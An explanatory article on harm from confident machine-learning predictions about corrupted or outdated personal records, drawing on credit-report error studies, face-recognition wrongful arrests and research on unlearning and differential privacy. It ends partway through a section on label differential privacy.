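# Harm from confident model predictions on wrong or outdated personal records, and defences against it

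## The threat: a confident answer about a wrong record

Test-time privacy means protecting a person from confident predictions that a machine-learning model makes on a wrong, corrupted or outdated record about them. "Test time" is when someone runs a finished model on data, while training time is when a developer builds it. A record is any data about the person that goes into the model, such as a photo, a credit file or a criminal record. Insurers, employers, lenders and police forces can treat the model's output as grounds to refuse or arrest someone, whether the output is true or false.

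Ashiq, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) introduced the threat with an example in *Inducing Uncertainty on Open-Weight Models for Test-Time Privacy in Image Recognition*. A model provider trains a model to sort skin photos into harmless conditions such as "Benign Keratosis" and serious ones such as "Melanoma", and publishes it for anyone to download. Someone with a harmless birthmark posts a picture of it on a public health forum to get advice, but a compression error during the upload badly distorts the birthmark in the image. A health insurer that scrapes public forums to build risk profiles runs the downloaded model on the distorted photo, and the model classifies it as "Melanoma" with high confidence. The result is automatically added to the person's risk profile, and the insurer refuses to cover them.

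The case is hypothetical and involves no break-in. The photo and the model were both public, and the model may even have worked as designed, since the distorted image could well resemble a melanoma.

### Scores, probabilities and confidence

The model in the example is a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and architecture (the plan for combining them), then run the model privately or alter it.

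The classifier first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class the photo might belong to. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the total. Suppose a classifier with three classes produces logits of 4, 2 and 1 for the distorted birthmark.

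| Class | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 4 | 54.60 | 0.844 |
| Benign keratosis | 2 | 7.39 | 0.114 |
| Dysplastic nevus | 1 | 2.72 | 0.042 |
| Total | | 64.71 | 1.000 |

Confidence is the probability of the top class, here 0.844. A lead of only two points in the logits makes "Melanoma" more than seven times as probable as the next class. This classifier has no class for "the file is damaged", so even for a ruined image or a picture of a car, the probabilities of its three classes would still add up to 1.

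A model that reports a confidence of 0.844 is not necessarily right 84% of the time. Ashiq and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that classifiers are often poorly calibrated in this way, but reply that people who use models commonly read softmax outputs as confidence anyway. That reply is good enough for this threat, because the insurer acts on the number it sees.

The confidence distance is used to compare models with different numbers of classes. It is the top probability minus 1/K, where K is the number of classes. The definition also floors the distance at zero, but this never changes the result because the largest of K probabilities that add up to 1 is always at least 1/K. In the worked example, which has three classes, the distance is 0.844 − 0.333, or 0.511, out of a possible 0.667. A distance of 0.2 leaves an adversary 30% confident with ten classes and 21% confident with a hundred.

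A low confidence distance does not guarantee that the probabilities are nearly equal. With ten classes, a model could give 0.30, 0.28, 0.28 and 0.14 to four of them and nothing to the other six, and the distance would still be 0.2. Ashiq and colleagues accept this, but reply that an adversary with so little confidence in the best answer has no useful grounds to act on it. That holds if the decision depends on a single class. An insurer, however, may not care which cancer a photo shows. If the three leading classes were all malignant, the insurer could add their probabilities and get 0.86. The measure is therefore safest to rely on when it is close to zero, because the combined probability of any group of classes is then close to its share of an even split.

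### The threat as a game

The threat model is a security game, a format from cryptography that specifies the players, what each one knows, the order in which they move and what counts as winning. This game has three players.

- **Whoever corrupts the data** moves first. This player needs no knowledge of the model and need not intend any harm. In the skin-photo example it is a faulty upload.
- **The model provider** holds the trained model and a list of protected records, the ones on which the model should be uncertain. The provider does not know which prediction would hurt the person, or who would use it.
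- **The adversary** holds the weights, the architecture and the protected records themselves, but not their true labels. The insurer has the photo and lacks the dermatologist's diagnosis.

An "adversary" may be malicious or merely indifferent. In another example from Ashiq and colleagues, an employer runs a crime-prediction model on a corrupted criminal record, having ignored or never seen a warning that the record was corrupted.

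After the record becomes wrong, the provider alters the model to protect that record and releases the altered model. The adversary downloads it and runs it on the record. The adversary wins by getting a confident prediction, which the paper calls a "warrant" for harming the person. The provider wins if the adversary can only guess at the output. The order of moves matters in practice because a provider who has already published the original weights cannot recall the copies, and an adversary who kept one has no reason to download the safer version.

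Two assumptions in this game determine what a defence has to achieve. The first is that the adversary has the model's weights. If the insurer could only send photos to a website and read the replies, the provider could intercept the photo of the birthmark and withhold the answer. An adversary who runs the model privately can find and delete any such filter, so the protection has to be in the weights.

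The other assumption is that the provider knows which records are bad, but not which prediction would do harm or who would be using it. The provider therefore cannot simply teach the model a safer answer. For example, "Benign Keratosis" looks safe if the user is an insurer, but it is dangerous if the user is a doctor and the patient is ill.

If the provider does not know which one of K classes would hurt the person, it can best limit the worst case by giving every class equal probability. The harmful class could be the one with the highest probability, so the provider has to make that probability as low as possible. K probabilities that add up to 1 cannot all be below 1/K, and the highest equals 1/K only when they are all equal. In the three-class example, the logits would be equal, each class would get a probability of 0.333, and the confidence distance would be zero. Ashiq and colleagues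 retrain the model to produce outputs close to this on protected records while staying accurate on the others.

The argument depends on the assumption that the provider doesn't know who will use the model or how. A provider who knew that only insurers would use the skin classifier, and that they penalise only "Melanoma", could protect the person by lowering that one probability. Providers of open-weight models rarely know such things, so the assumption seems realistic.

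It is much less obvious that the provider would know which records are bad. The person in the example may not have noticed that the upload distorted the photo, and has no way of knowing that an insurer copied it. Someone would have to spot the error and report it to the provider of a model that the person has probably never heard of. Even then, the provider could change only the model, not the forum's or the insurer's copy of the photo.

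Ashiq and colleagues follow the custom in privacy research and concentrate on protecting records that were in the training data. The birthmark photo may well have appeared after training ended, but they report that their method can also make a model uncertain about records outside the training set.

### Corrupted, mistaken and outdated records

A record can be bad in different ways, and the relation between the record, the prediction and the person changes with each.

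A corrupted record is one so damaged that it no longer describes anybody, like the birthmark photo. Ashiq and colleagues add a corrupted history of rent payments that leads a bank's model to reject a mortgage applicant, and a corrupted accident history that leaves a driver without car insurance. They note that American motor-vehicle departments have been selling driving records, so such data is available.

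A mistaken record is intact but false, because it either belongs to the wrong person or states a wrong fact about the right one. In one example, a news site runs an article about a businessperson and mistakenly puts a photo of someone unrelated at the top. The photo is undamaged, but it is paired with the wrong story. A text-to-image model trained on web pages then generates the stranger's likeness when given a prompt that resembles the headline.

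An outdated record was once true. For example, a credit file may list an unpaid debt that the borrower has since cleared. A lending model may process that file correctly, and people with such files may default more often than others, but the prediction is still wrong about this borrower. Outdated records are hard to catch because an old credit file looks exactly like a current one, whereas someone who opens a distorted photo may see that something is wrong. Testing the model's accuracy will not expose the problem either, because the model has made no error on the data it received.

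Ashiq and colleagues also mention confidential data, which extends the idea beyond wrong records. They compare the model to a person who has read a confidential document and must not act on it. If the data are true and the prediction is correct, the complaint is that someone used the information at all, and making the model uncertain would withhold a correct answer.

### An adversary who already has the record

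Most research on privacy in machine learning assumes an attacker who wants information they lack. *Predictability as a Fine-Grained Measure for Privacy* (2026) describes the goal of a private learning algorithm as preventing an attacker from extracting sensitive unknown information about an individual from the algorithm's output. It measures privacy loss by how much more accurately the attacker can answer a sensitive question after seeing that output. By that measure the insurer has learned nothing, because "melanoma" is false and makes its picture of the person less accurate, but the person is still without cover.

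Attacks at the prediction stage follow the same pattern. The adversary in *Robust Privacy* (2026) knows everything about a person except one sensitive attribute, submits the record to the model with each candidate value in turn, and infers the missing value from the labels the model returns. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) describes a related attack, "prediction leakage", in which someone sees the prediction about a person and infers a hidden attribute from it. The attack succeeds only if the prediction depends statistically on that attribute. The insurer doesn't need this dependence, because it already has the photo and can use the prediction whether or not it is correct.

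Ashiq and colleagues therefore do not treat some events as violations even though they would count as breaches elsewhere. An adversary might discover that a record was on the protected list, or reconstruct the photo from the model, but neither event yields a confident prediction. Conversely, a violation can occur even if the model reveals nothing about its training data, because it can still confidently classify the birthmark as a melanoma.

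Some researchers would object that none of this concerns privacy, a view that Ashiq and colleagues associate with the computer scientist Frank McSherry and others. On this view, a model that works as expected violates nobody's privacy, since it has only learned something general about the world, and any leak happened when the photo became public. Ashiq and colleagues reply that privacy, in a dictionary sense, means protection from unfair interference or intrusion, and that developers routinely train and run models on public data that is obsolete or corrupted. They do not blame the provider for an accurate prediction on the record, and only want to give the provider a way to guard against misuse of the prediction. The dispute is partly about what "privacy" means, and one can agree with McSherry that the model leaked nothing and still think the refused applicant deserves protection.

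### The name and the paper

Ashiq and colleagues point out that earlier work used "test-time privacy" for defences against model inversion, in which an attacker works backwards from a model's outputs to the data behind them. Yang, Chang and Liang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*, trained a second neural network to reconstruct an input from the target model's prediction values alone, even when the attacker saw only some of those values. The inputs at risk include those that users submit at test time. Ashiq and colleagues also place Tran and Fioretto (2023), *Personalized Privacy Auditing and Optimization at Test Time*, in this older tradition. The two meanings call for different defences, because the older one concerns protecting an input that the attacker does not have.

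The newer meaning dates from 15 September 2025, when the first version of the paper appeared as *Inducing Uncertainty for Test-Time Privacy*. Its abstract covered machine-learning models in general and "incorrect or obsolete data". The second and latest version, dated 29 September 2025, added open-weight models and image recognition to the title. Its abstract mentions only incorrect personal data, although the body still mentions obsolete data. Ashiq gives the venue as the Workshop on Regulatable ML (RegML) at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference. According to RegML's *Call for Papers*, the workshop used double-blind review and is non-archival, so its papers do not enter formal proceedings.

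The narrower title fits the evidence better. The method applies only to classifiers, which excludes the text-to-image model in the news example, and the experiments use only image data. The paper describes the threat for credit files, rent histories and criminal records, where a bad entry can lose someone a loan or a job, but it does not test the defence on them.

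## From a bad record to a harmful decision

The skin-photo example is hypothetical, but wrong records are common, and people have gone to jail after software matched their face to a stranger's. For a bad record to do harm, a model has to give a confident answer based on it, and someone has to act on that answer before the person affected can correct the record. The evidence on these steps comes mainly from credit reporting and policing in the United States.

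### How often records are wrong

Three national agencies keep credit files on about 200 million Americans. About 30,000 lenders, debt collectors, public offices and other organisations voluntarily send information to these agencies. When someone applies for credit or insurance, a model can turn the file into a score that predicts how risky that person is.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, studied errors in these files in 2012 and published a summary and a follow-up in its *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015). The 1,001 randomly chosen participants looked for mistakes in their credit reports from all three agencies with a researcher's help, then disputed any error that might affect their credit score. The researchers then obtained new reports and compared them with the old ones.

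| Outcome | People | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged at least one error that could affect a score | 262 | 26% |
| Had at least one report changed after a dispute | 206 | 21% |
| Had a credit score change as a result | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier | 52 | 5% |

The 26% probably overstates the problem, because people can be mistaken about their own files. A year later, the researchers interviewed 121 participants whose disputes had left at least one item unchanged, and 37 accepted that the original information was correct. The 5% is a better measure of harm, because errors had put these people in a tier where a car loan might cost more. If the same share of everyone with a file were affected, that would be about ten million people.

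Most of the errors had small effects. The scores of more than half of the 129 people changed by fewer than 20 points. Only one participant in 250 had a change of more than 100 points, according to the FTC's announcement of the study, although that would still be about 800,000 people nationally. The figures are 14 years old, and the industry has since changed some of its practices.

Some errors arise when an agency decides whose file information belongs in. Agencies match on names, addresses, birth dates and Social Security numbers, but the number is often missing or mistyped, so they accept one that doesn't match if the other details match strongly enough. This keeps a typing error from leaving information out of the right person's file, but it can put a person's debts in the file of a relative with a similar name and the same address.

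Criminal records have the same weakness. In *The Problem with Criminal Records* (2024), Lageson and Stewart compared official state records for 101 people with two private background checks, one regulated by federal law and one unregulated. The regulated check had at least one false-positive error, an entry the official record did not support, for 60% of participants, and the unregulated check had one for 50%. On each check, about nine in ten participants had the opposite error, with something missing. The regulated checks left out 672 of the 1,323 charges in the sample, according to Criminal Legal News.

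According to the University of Maryland, Lageson and Stewart blame much of this on software that links records by name, alias and birth date. They also found cases with no recorded outcome. An employer who reads such a record cannot tell whether a court dismissed the charge, so a record that was accurate on the day of the arrest has become misleading.

The 60% is not comparable with the FTC's 5%. Lageson and Stewart counted any false entry in a small group of people who had criminal records, so their study cannot show how often someone with a clean history acquires a false record. Some of the errors they found would help an applicant, since a missing charge makes a record look better than it is.

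### Why a model can be confident about a bad record

A lending model calculates a score from whatever is in an applicant's file and cannot check whether the debts listed there belong to the applicant. In the FTC study, the company behind the widely used FICO credit score rescored the disputed reports, and correcting the file changed the score for 129 people.

Better calibration would not solve this problem. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen, so that about 80% of the borrowers given an 80% chance of default do default. Suppose 1,000 borrowers get that prediction, and 50 of them have a stranger's debts in their files and will not default. If 800 of the other 950 default, the model is perfectly calibrated at 80% but has still misjudged all 50. Their files look like those of borrowers who really owe such debts, so nothing in them would lower the model's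 confidence.

Many models are also badly calibrated. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss, Sun and Weinberger found that the deep networks of the time tended to be overconfident, meaning they were right less often than their probabilities implied. This is partly because, once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can still lower its loss by making the logits larger, which pushes the top probability towards 1.

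Guo and colleagues proposed a correction called temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number. In the earlier skin-photo calculation, the logits were 4, 2 and 1. Dividing them by 2 lowers the probability of "Melanoma" from 0.844 to 0.629 and leaves it as the top class. Developers normally choose the divisor using ordinary data, so temperature scaling reduces overconfidence on similar records but may not reduce it on corrupted ones.

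A corrupted record can be unlike anything in the training data, and a model may still make a confident prediction from it. Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that this can happen with ReLU networks, a common type of neural network in which each unit passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. As long as the same units stay at zero, every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The network therefore divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, each with its own linear formula.

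If an input is scaled up indefinitely, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because the number of regions is finite. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, the gap between the top logit and the others grows without limit, and the top softmax probability approaches 1.

Suppose the constants are zero and the logits are again 4, 2 and 1. Doubling the input doubles the logits to 8, 4 and 2, which raises the top probability from 0.844 to 0.980. Tripling the original input raises it to 0.997. The probability rises even though the larger input contains no new evidence for the class.

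This result has limited relevance to photos, because pixel values have a maximum and nobody can scale an image up forever. The theorem does not prove that a badly compressed photo will get a confident answer, and damage can also make a model less confident. A figure in a financial file may have no maximum. If a clerk adds three zeros to a debt and a lender's network uses the number unchanged, the file could be far from the training data. How often real corruption produces high confidence depends on the model and the damage, so it has to be measured.

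### Lookalikes in a face search

The best-documented individual cases involve face recognition. Police start with a probe image of an unknown suspect, such as a still from a security camera. Software converts the face into a set of numbers, compares them with those for every photo in a database, and returns a list of candidates ranked by similarity. Unlike the outputs of the classifiers described so far, the similarity scores are not probabilities that add up to 1, so confidence as defined for those classifiers does not apply directly.

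A face search also compares records about two people. The probe image shows whoever committed the crime, and the database photo shows the person police may arrest. Either image can be poor or out of date, but only the database photo is a record about the person at risk of arrest.

The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) sets out the weaknesses of these searches for a federal court. The ACLU, a civil-rights organisation, was arguing for the woman who had sued the police, but many of the brief's technical points come from official tests and a report by the US National Academies. Hats, shadows, blur, angled faces and old photos all make errors more likely. If the culprit is not in the database, every candidate on the list is innocent.

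A larger database also contains more lookalikes. The Michigan database in that case held more than five million arrest photos. If the software wrongly matched two different people only once in a million comparisons, a search of five million photos would still produce about five false matches on average. Even a very low error rate per comparison would therefore not make a match reliable.

The errors affect some groups more than others. In tests on good photos, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2019, some algorithms misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. The ACLU says people of colour are also overrepresented in arrest databases. The person arrested was Black in nearly every US lawsuit over a false match that the ACLU knew of by December 2024.

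### Why people act on the output

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice instead of seeking and weighing other information. The ACLU, citing a 2010 review by the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey, argues that this bias can affect a face search twice. An analyst may trust the ranking and assume that the right person is on the list. A detective, who often sees only the candidate the analyst picked, may look for evidence to confirm the choice and miss evidence against it.

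Human reviewers often make mistakes even without automation bias. In a 2015 study by David White and colleagues, people using face recognition software were wrong about half the time when deciding which face on a candidate list matched the search image. The result shows that matching unfamiliar faces is hard, but it does not measure automation bias, which would require comparing people who saw the computer's suggestion with people who judged the same faces without it.

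A witness who picks a face match out of a photo lineup does not independently confirm it. In Detroit, police followed up face matches by showing a witness six photos, one of the software's candidate and five of other people chosen by an officer. The software had selected the candidate from a huge database for resembling the culprit, so the candidate was likely to look most like the culprit, even if innocent. When the witness chose that photo, police appeared to have two pieces of evidence, but both depended on the same resemblance.

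The ACLU knew of three wrongful arrests in Detroit that followed this pattern. In all three, the witness picked the person the software had wrongly suggested, which shows that a human check can repeat the software's error. These cases can't show how often such lineups fail, since they came to light because they went wrong.

### What the person cannot see

People can at least read their own credit files, but they don't always get an answer when they dispute an entry. Of the 121 people in the FTC's follow-up interviews, 49 said the credit bureau had never told them it was leaving a disputed item unchanged. Another 56 remembered getting a notice, but 29 of them said it gave no explanation. They were recalling events from a year earlier, so some may have forgotten a letter.

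Of the 84 people who still believed their file was wrong, 42 planned to drop the matter, most often because they thought the error unimportant or had no interest in pursuing it. Corrections tended to last. Only two of the 202 people with corrected reports had a deleted negative item reappear within a year.

A suspect usually has less information. The ACLU's brief cites a 2024 *Washington Post* investigation for which police departments in 15 states supplied records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations that used face recognition. The authorities routinely did not tell defendants about the software. Someone who does not know about the face search has no reason to ask how old the photo was or how many other candidates the software returned.

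### Robert Williams and the expired licence

The ACLU of Georgia lists more than a dozen wrongful arrests in which police relied on face recognition. Robert Williams's arrest in Michigan was the first to become public, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, and it is the clearest example of a problem with an old record. Most of the details come from his side's account in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023).

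In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Security cameras recorded him from above, at a distance and in poor light, and he was wearing a baseball cap. Five months later a detective sent a still from the video for a face search, and the Michigan State Police returned a report naming Williams as a lead. The matching image was the photo from his expired driving licence. The state also had a newer licence photo of Williams, but it did not come up as a likely match.

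The report warned in capital letters that it was not a positive identification and did not justify an arrest. It gave no confidence score and listed no other candidates, and Detroit police asked for neither.

A second detective, who took over the case in May 2019, put Williams's current licence photo in a six-photo lineup. The store did not want its employees to appear in court, so he showed the lineup to a security contractor who had seen only the video. Police had told her about the face match. She compared the lineup with a still from the same footage and chose Williams.

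The detective requested an arrest warrant that day. He wrote that face recognition had produced a "hit" on Williams, but left out that the photo was expired and that the contractor had not witnessed the theft. A magistrate approved the warrant. In January 2020 police arrested Williams in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. Williams had been driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft. The city later agreed to pay him $300,000, as White (2024) reported for the Associated Press.

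The software wrongly matched a poor probe image of the thief to Williams's licence photo, which was genuine but out of date. Something about that photo, whether Williams's age, his expression or the lighting, made it a likelier match than his newer one. The rule printed on the report was sound, but the detective ignored it.

He was careless at best. Detroit's police chief at the time called the investigation sloppy, and Williams alleged that the omissions were reckless or deliberate. The magistrate could not have known what the request left out.

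### Porcha Woodruff and the four-year-old photo

Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023 over a carjacking. They had run a face search on video from a petrol station, and the software returned 73 candidates, at least 72 of whom were not the woman in the video. The image that led police to Woodruff was from 2019. The woman in the video wore a hat that covered her forehead and was looking to one side, while Woodruff had no hat and a different expression in her photo.

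Police put an old photo of Woodruff in a lineup, and the carjacking victim picked her. This was stronger evidence than in Williams's case because the victim had seen the crime. But it was flawed in the same way, since the software had selected Woodruff for her resemblance to the suspect.

Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police came to her door. According to the Jewish World Review, her lawsuit alleged that the detective admitted the victim had never described a pregnant woman, then sent Woodruff back to a cell. She also complained that police had not used a more recent driving licence photo. The ACLU had learned from Williams's lawsuit that Michigan's search systems could return years-old photos without alerting the user to newer ones.

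It is unclear whether a newer photo would have helped her, because nobody has reported how her later licence photo would have scored. In Williams's case, the newer photo did not come up as a likely match. The known errors in her case are the false match and a lineup that made the match look confirmed.

Whether the detective was careless is disputed. A judge dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit in August 2025, finding that her side had not shown that the detective lacked sufficient grounds for an arrest, and that the detective did not immediately know of evidence clearing Woodruff. On this account, the detective was misled more than careless. Woodruff's lawyer, who planned to appeal, told Michigan Public (2025) that police should have kept investigating. The decision rule was also at fault because it let a match and a lineup count as separate evidence, a practice Detroit has since banned.

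### False matches without a known bad record

In other cases, there is no sign that the record about the arrested person was wrong. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, accused a man named Dillon of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's, although he told them he was more than 300 miles away at the time. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* describes the face match as the key evidence against his alibi. The authorities later cleared him.

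Dillon's lawyers allege in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that the image of the suspect was poor, that police showed the photo lineup to someone who had not seen the crime, and that an officer deliberately withheld evidence in Dillon's favour. The bad record was the picture of the real suspect, so correcting a record about Dillon would not have helped him.

Angela Lipps spent about six months in jail after police in Fargo, North Dakota, used face recognition to link her to a bank fraud. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reports that Lipps had never been to North Dakota and that her bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time. Fargo's then police chief admitted errors in the investigation. On these facts, police were careless and the model matched the wrong person, but there is no evidence that the photo of Lipps was old or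 altered. Her bank records, which were correct and available, would have exposed the mistake.

The decision-maker's role is clearest in the case of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested in 2024 over an allegedly fraudulent cheque. He accuses a detective in Florence, Kentucky, of relying solely on a face match, though department policy allowed such matches only as leads. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. If his account of the investigation is right, which a court has yet to decide, the detective broke a suitable rule.

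### How closely the evidence fits the threat

None of the arrests clearly fits the threat that Ashiq and colleagues describe. Williams's case comes closest, because an outdated record about him produced the match that police used to arrest him. But the detective never received a confidence score, so the certainty may have come entirely from the word "hit" in the detective's warrant request. Woodruff's case also involved an old photo, but there is less evidence that the photo's age made a difference. The cases of Dillon, Lipps and Osorio only resemble the threat.

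The FTC's credit study fits better in one respect, because it shows wrong records changing a model's output for a known share of people, in some cases by enough to affect the price of a loan. But it did not measure the model's confidence or track whether anyone was refused credit.

The background-check study doesn't show that a model's predictions caused harm. Lageson and Stewart's interviews describe errors that limited people's access to jobs, education and housing. Software helped to create the bad records, but an employer can turn someone down after simply reading a false conviction, without a model making a prediction from it.

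None of these cases is known to have involved a downloaded open-weight model. Detroit and the Michigan State Police bought their search system from DataWorks, which recommended face recognition algorithms from two other vendors. Credit scores also come from commercial models. Ashiq and colleagues give only hypothetical examples.

The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that such cases never happen. Williams could trace his arrest to a face search because police had left written records and a lawsuit let his lawyers question the people involved. An insurer that ran a downloaded model on its own computers would not have to tell the model provider how it was using the model, and a rejected applicant might never learn that there was a prediction to challenge.

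## Why deletion, differential privacy and deliberate mislabelling leave people exposed

Someone who learns of a harmful prediction can ask the model provider to delete their record, and European law gives people a right to deletion. A provider can also train with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record influences a model, or deliberately teach the model a wrong answer for the record. These remedies change the weights, so an adversary who downloads the model cannot simply remove them. But the model can still make a confident prediction about the person.

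### Deletion and the retrained model

Deleting a photo from the provider's files does not change a model already trained on it. Machine unlearning also changes the model, so that it resembles one trained without the photo. The usual comparison is with a model retrained from scratch on only the remaining records. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, call this retraining the gold standard, although they say it is often too expensive or practically impossible.

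Two training runs rarely produce identical weights, because training starts from random numbers and takes the records in random order. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, therefore call unlearning exact if it produces every possible set of weights with the same probability as retraining without the deleted records. For neural networks, the only exact methods they know of retrain all or part of the system. Methods that need less computation approximate the result, and their developers usually cannot prove how closely.

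A provider that has thrown away its training data may be unable even to approximate the model it would have trained without the deleted records. Radić and colleagues prove that the original model and the deleted records do not always contain enough information to do this. Suppose a model stores only the smallest number with a positive label in its training data. A dataset with positive labels at 3 and 5 and another with positive labels at 3 and 9 both produce a model that stores 3. If someone then asks the provider to delete 3, the correct new value is 5 for the first dataset and 9 for the second, but the provider has the same model and the same request in both cases.

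For the person in the skin-photo example, even perfect unlearning might not help.

### Why the prediction survives

The skin classifier learned what melanoma looks like from many people's photos. If the distorted birthmark looks like the melanomas in those photos, a model trained without its photo will still classify it as "Melanoma".

Zhao and colleagues measured how much training on a particular record changes a model's answer. Their memorisation score is the probability that a model trained with the record predicts the record's training label, minus the same probability for a model trained without it. If these probabilities are 100% and 95%, the score is 0.05, and deleting the record will rarely change the answer.

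They calculated this score for the photos in two standard datasets: CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as cats and ships, and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. They then retrained models without the 3,000 least memorised photos, the 3,000 most memorised, or 3,000 in between. The original models had classified almost all of these photos correctly. The table shows the share of the removed photos that the retrained models still classified correctly.

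| Dataset | Least memorised | In between | Most memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 73.6% | 23.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.9% | 52.6% | 2.6% |

Retraining the model without the least memorised photos barely changed its accuracy on them, and Zhao and colleagues say that the vast majority of training examples are of this kind. Six unlearning methods that take less computation than retraining also left accuracy above 98% on the least memorised CIFAR-10 photos. Zhao and colleagues score each method by how closely its accuracy matches that of retraining, with 1 for a perfect match. The original model scored 0.988 on these photos, so a provider could come close to matching retraining without changing the model.

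These figures measure accuracy, but an adversary looks for confident predictions. Ashiq and colleagues measured the average confidence distance on 100 protected records before and after retraining the model without them. Their tests included images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and house numbers (SVHN).

| Dataset and network | Before | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ResNet18 | 0.877 | 0.876 |
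| SVHN, ResNet50 | 0.980 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 0.900 | 0.891 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 0.902 | 0.765 |

On CIFAR-10, the model's average confidence on the deleted photos fell from about 100% to 99%, so an adversary would hardly notice the deletion. On CIFAR-100, it fell further, from 91% to 78%. That dataset has only 600 photos per class, compared with 6,000 in CIFAR-10, so each photo probably matters more. Because 78% is an average, the model could still be certain about most of the deleted photos and unsure about a few.

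Retraining did not always lower confidence. The distance for a ResNet50 on TinyImageNet, another set of photos, rose from 0.812 to 0.924. Removing 100 photos is unlikely to have raised the model's confidence on them, so the rise probably came from chance differences between training runs.

Research on how deletion affects accuracy also suggests that most records have little individual influence. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) examines a method that adds random noise to a model's weights to hide any remaining trace of a deleted record. Under a strict privacy setting, adding the same amount of noise for every request cut a simple CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 98.1% to 41.8%. Fitting the noise to each record's influence kept average accuracy at 95.2%, and 76% of possible requests lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. This helps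 providers honour deletion requests, but removing a person's record will usually do little to change the model's answer about them.

### When deletion helps and when it backfires

Deleting an unusual record that the model has memorised can change the model's prediction for it. Suppose the provider's training data included a clear photo of a harmless birthmark wrongly labelled "Melanoma". The model would learn from other photos of birthmarks to predict "Benign Keratosis", so it could predict "Melanoma" for this one only by memorising it. Retraining without the photo would probably correct the prediction.

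The distorted photo is a different kind of error because the image itself is wrong. It may look like many real melanomas, and deleting it does not remove what the model learned from photos of those. The same is true of an outdated credit file that still lists a debt the borrower has paid. A lending model learned from thousands of other borrowers how such debts relate to default, and it will apply that pattern to the old file whether or not the file was in its training data.

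Deletion could even create the harmful prediction. Suppose the distorted photo was in the training data with its correct label, "Benign Keratosis". A model that had memorised this exception would predict the label correctly, but if the provider deleted the photo and retrained the model, it would follow the general pattern and predict "Melanoma". In this hypothetical case the photo has a high memorisation score, which means that a model trained without it is much less likely to predict its label.

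A retrained model may be confident in its wrong answers. The retrained models were 2.6% accurate on the most memorised CIFAR-100 photos, so they usually predicted a class other than the label, but accuracy doesn't measure how confident they were. Unlearning doesn't target any level of confidence, so it doesn't ensure that an adversary will see an uncertain prediction.

Unlearning aims to produce a model that behaves as if it had been retrained without the deleted records. Requiring the model to be uncertain about those records instead would mean giving up that goal. If a retrained model would be 99% confident about a deleted photo, a model that is uncertain about it does not match the retrained one. Ashiq and colleagues accept this and say that their method is not an unlearning algorithm. A provider cannot certify both that a model's predictions on a set of records match a retrained model's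 and that those predictions are as uncertain as possible.

### What differential privacy limits

Differential privacy applies during training. It requires that adding, removing or changing one record should make little difference to the probability of any outcome. Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy*, state the condition for a randomised algorithm A and any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record:

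Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here S is any set of possible results, such as all the trained models that share some property. The number ε limits the factor by which the probability can grow, to about 1.11 at ε = 0.1 and about 7.4 at ε = 2. δ is a small extra allowance, and setting it to zero gives the strictest version. Researchers use the same inequality to define approximate unlearning, comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one.

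The differential privacy condition does not specify what a model should predict. In the skin-photo case, it can even imply that the harmful prediction will persist. Let S be the set of models that do *not* confidently classify the birthmark as melanoma. Suppose other people's photos show the pattern so clearly that training without the birthmark produces a model in S only 1% of the time. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, training with the birthmark can produce one at most 1.1% of the time, so at least 98.9% of training runs will still give the insurer a confident prediction of melanoma. At ε = 2, the lower bound is 92.6%.

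Differential privacy helps where a model would otherwise memorise someone's record. It can stop a single mislabelled photo from having much effect, and it makes it harder for an adversary to infer the record's contents from the model. But it doesn't protect the person from the insurer, which already has the photo and needs only a working classifier.

A guarantee about a model's behaviour does not imply differential privacy either. *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning* (2026) presents an unlearning method designed to guarantee how the resulting model behaves, but states that the method is not differentially private. Someone who knew the training data, the original and unlearned models, and the procedure could in theory identify the deleted records by trying every possibility.

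### Hiding the labels

Label differential privacy protects only the label of each record and treats the photo as public. It applies the same inequality to datasets that differ only in the label of one example. This seems closer to the insurer's position, since the insurer has the photo but not the diagnosis.

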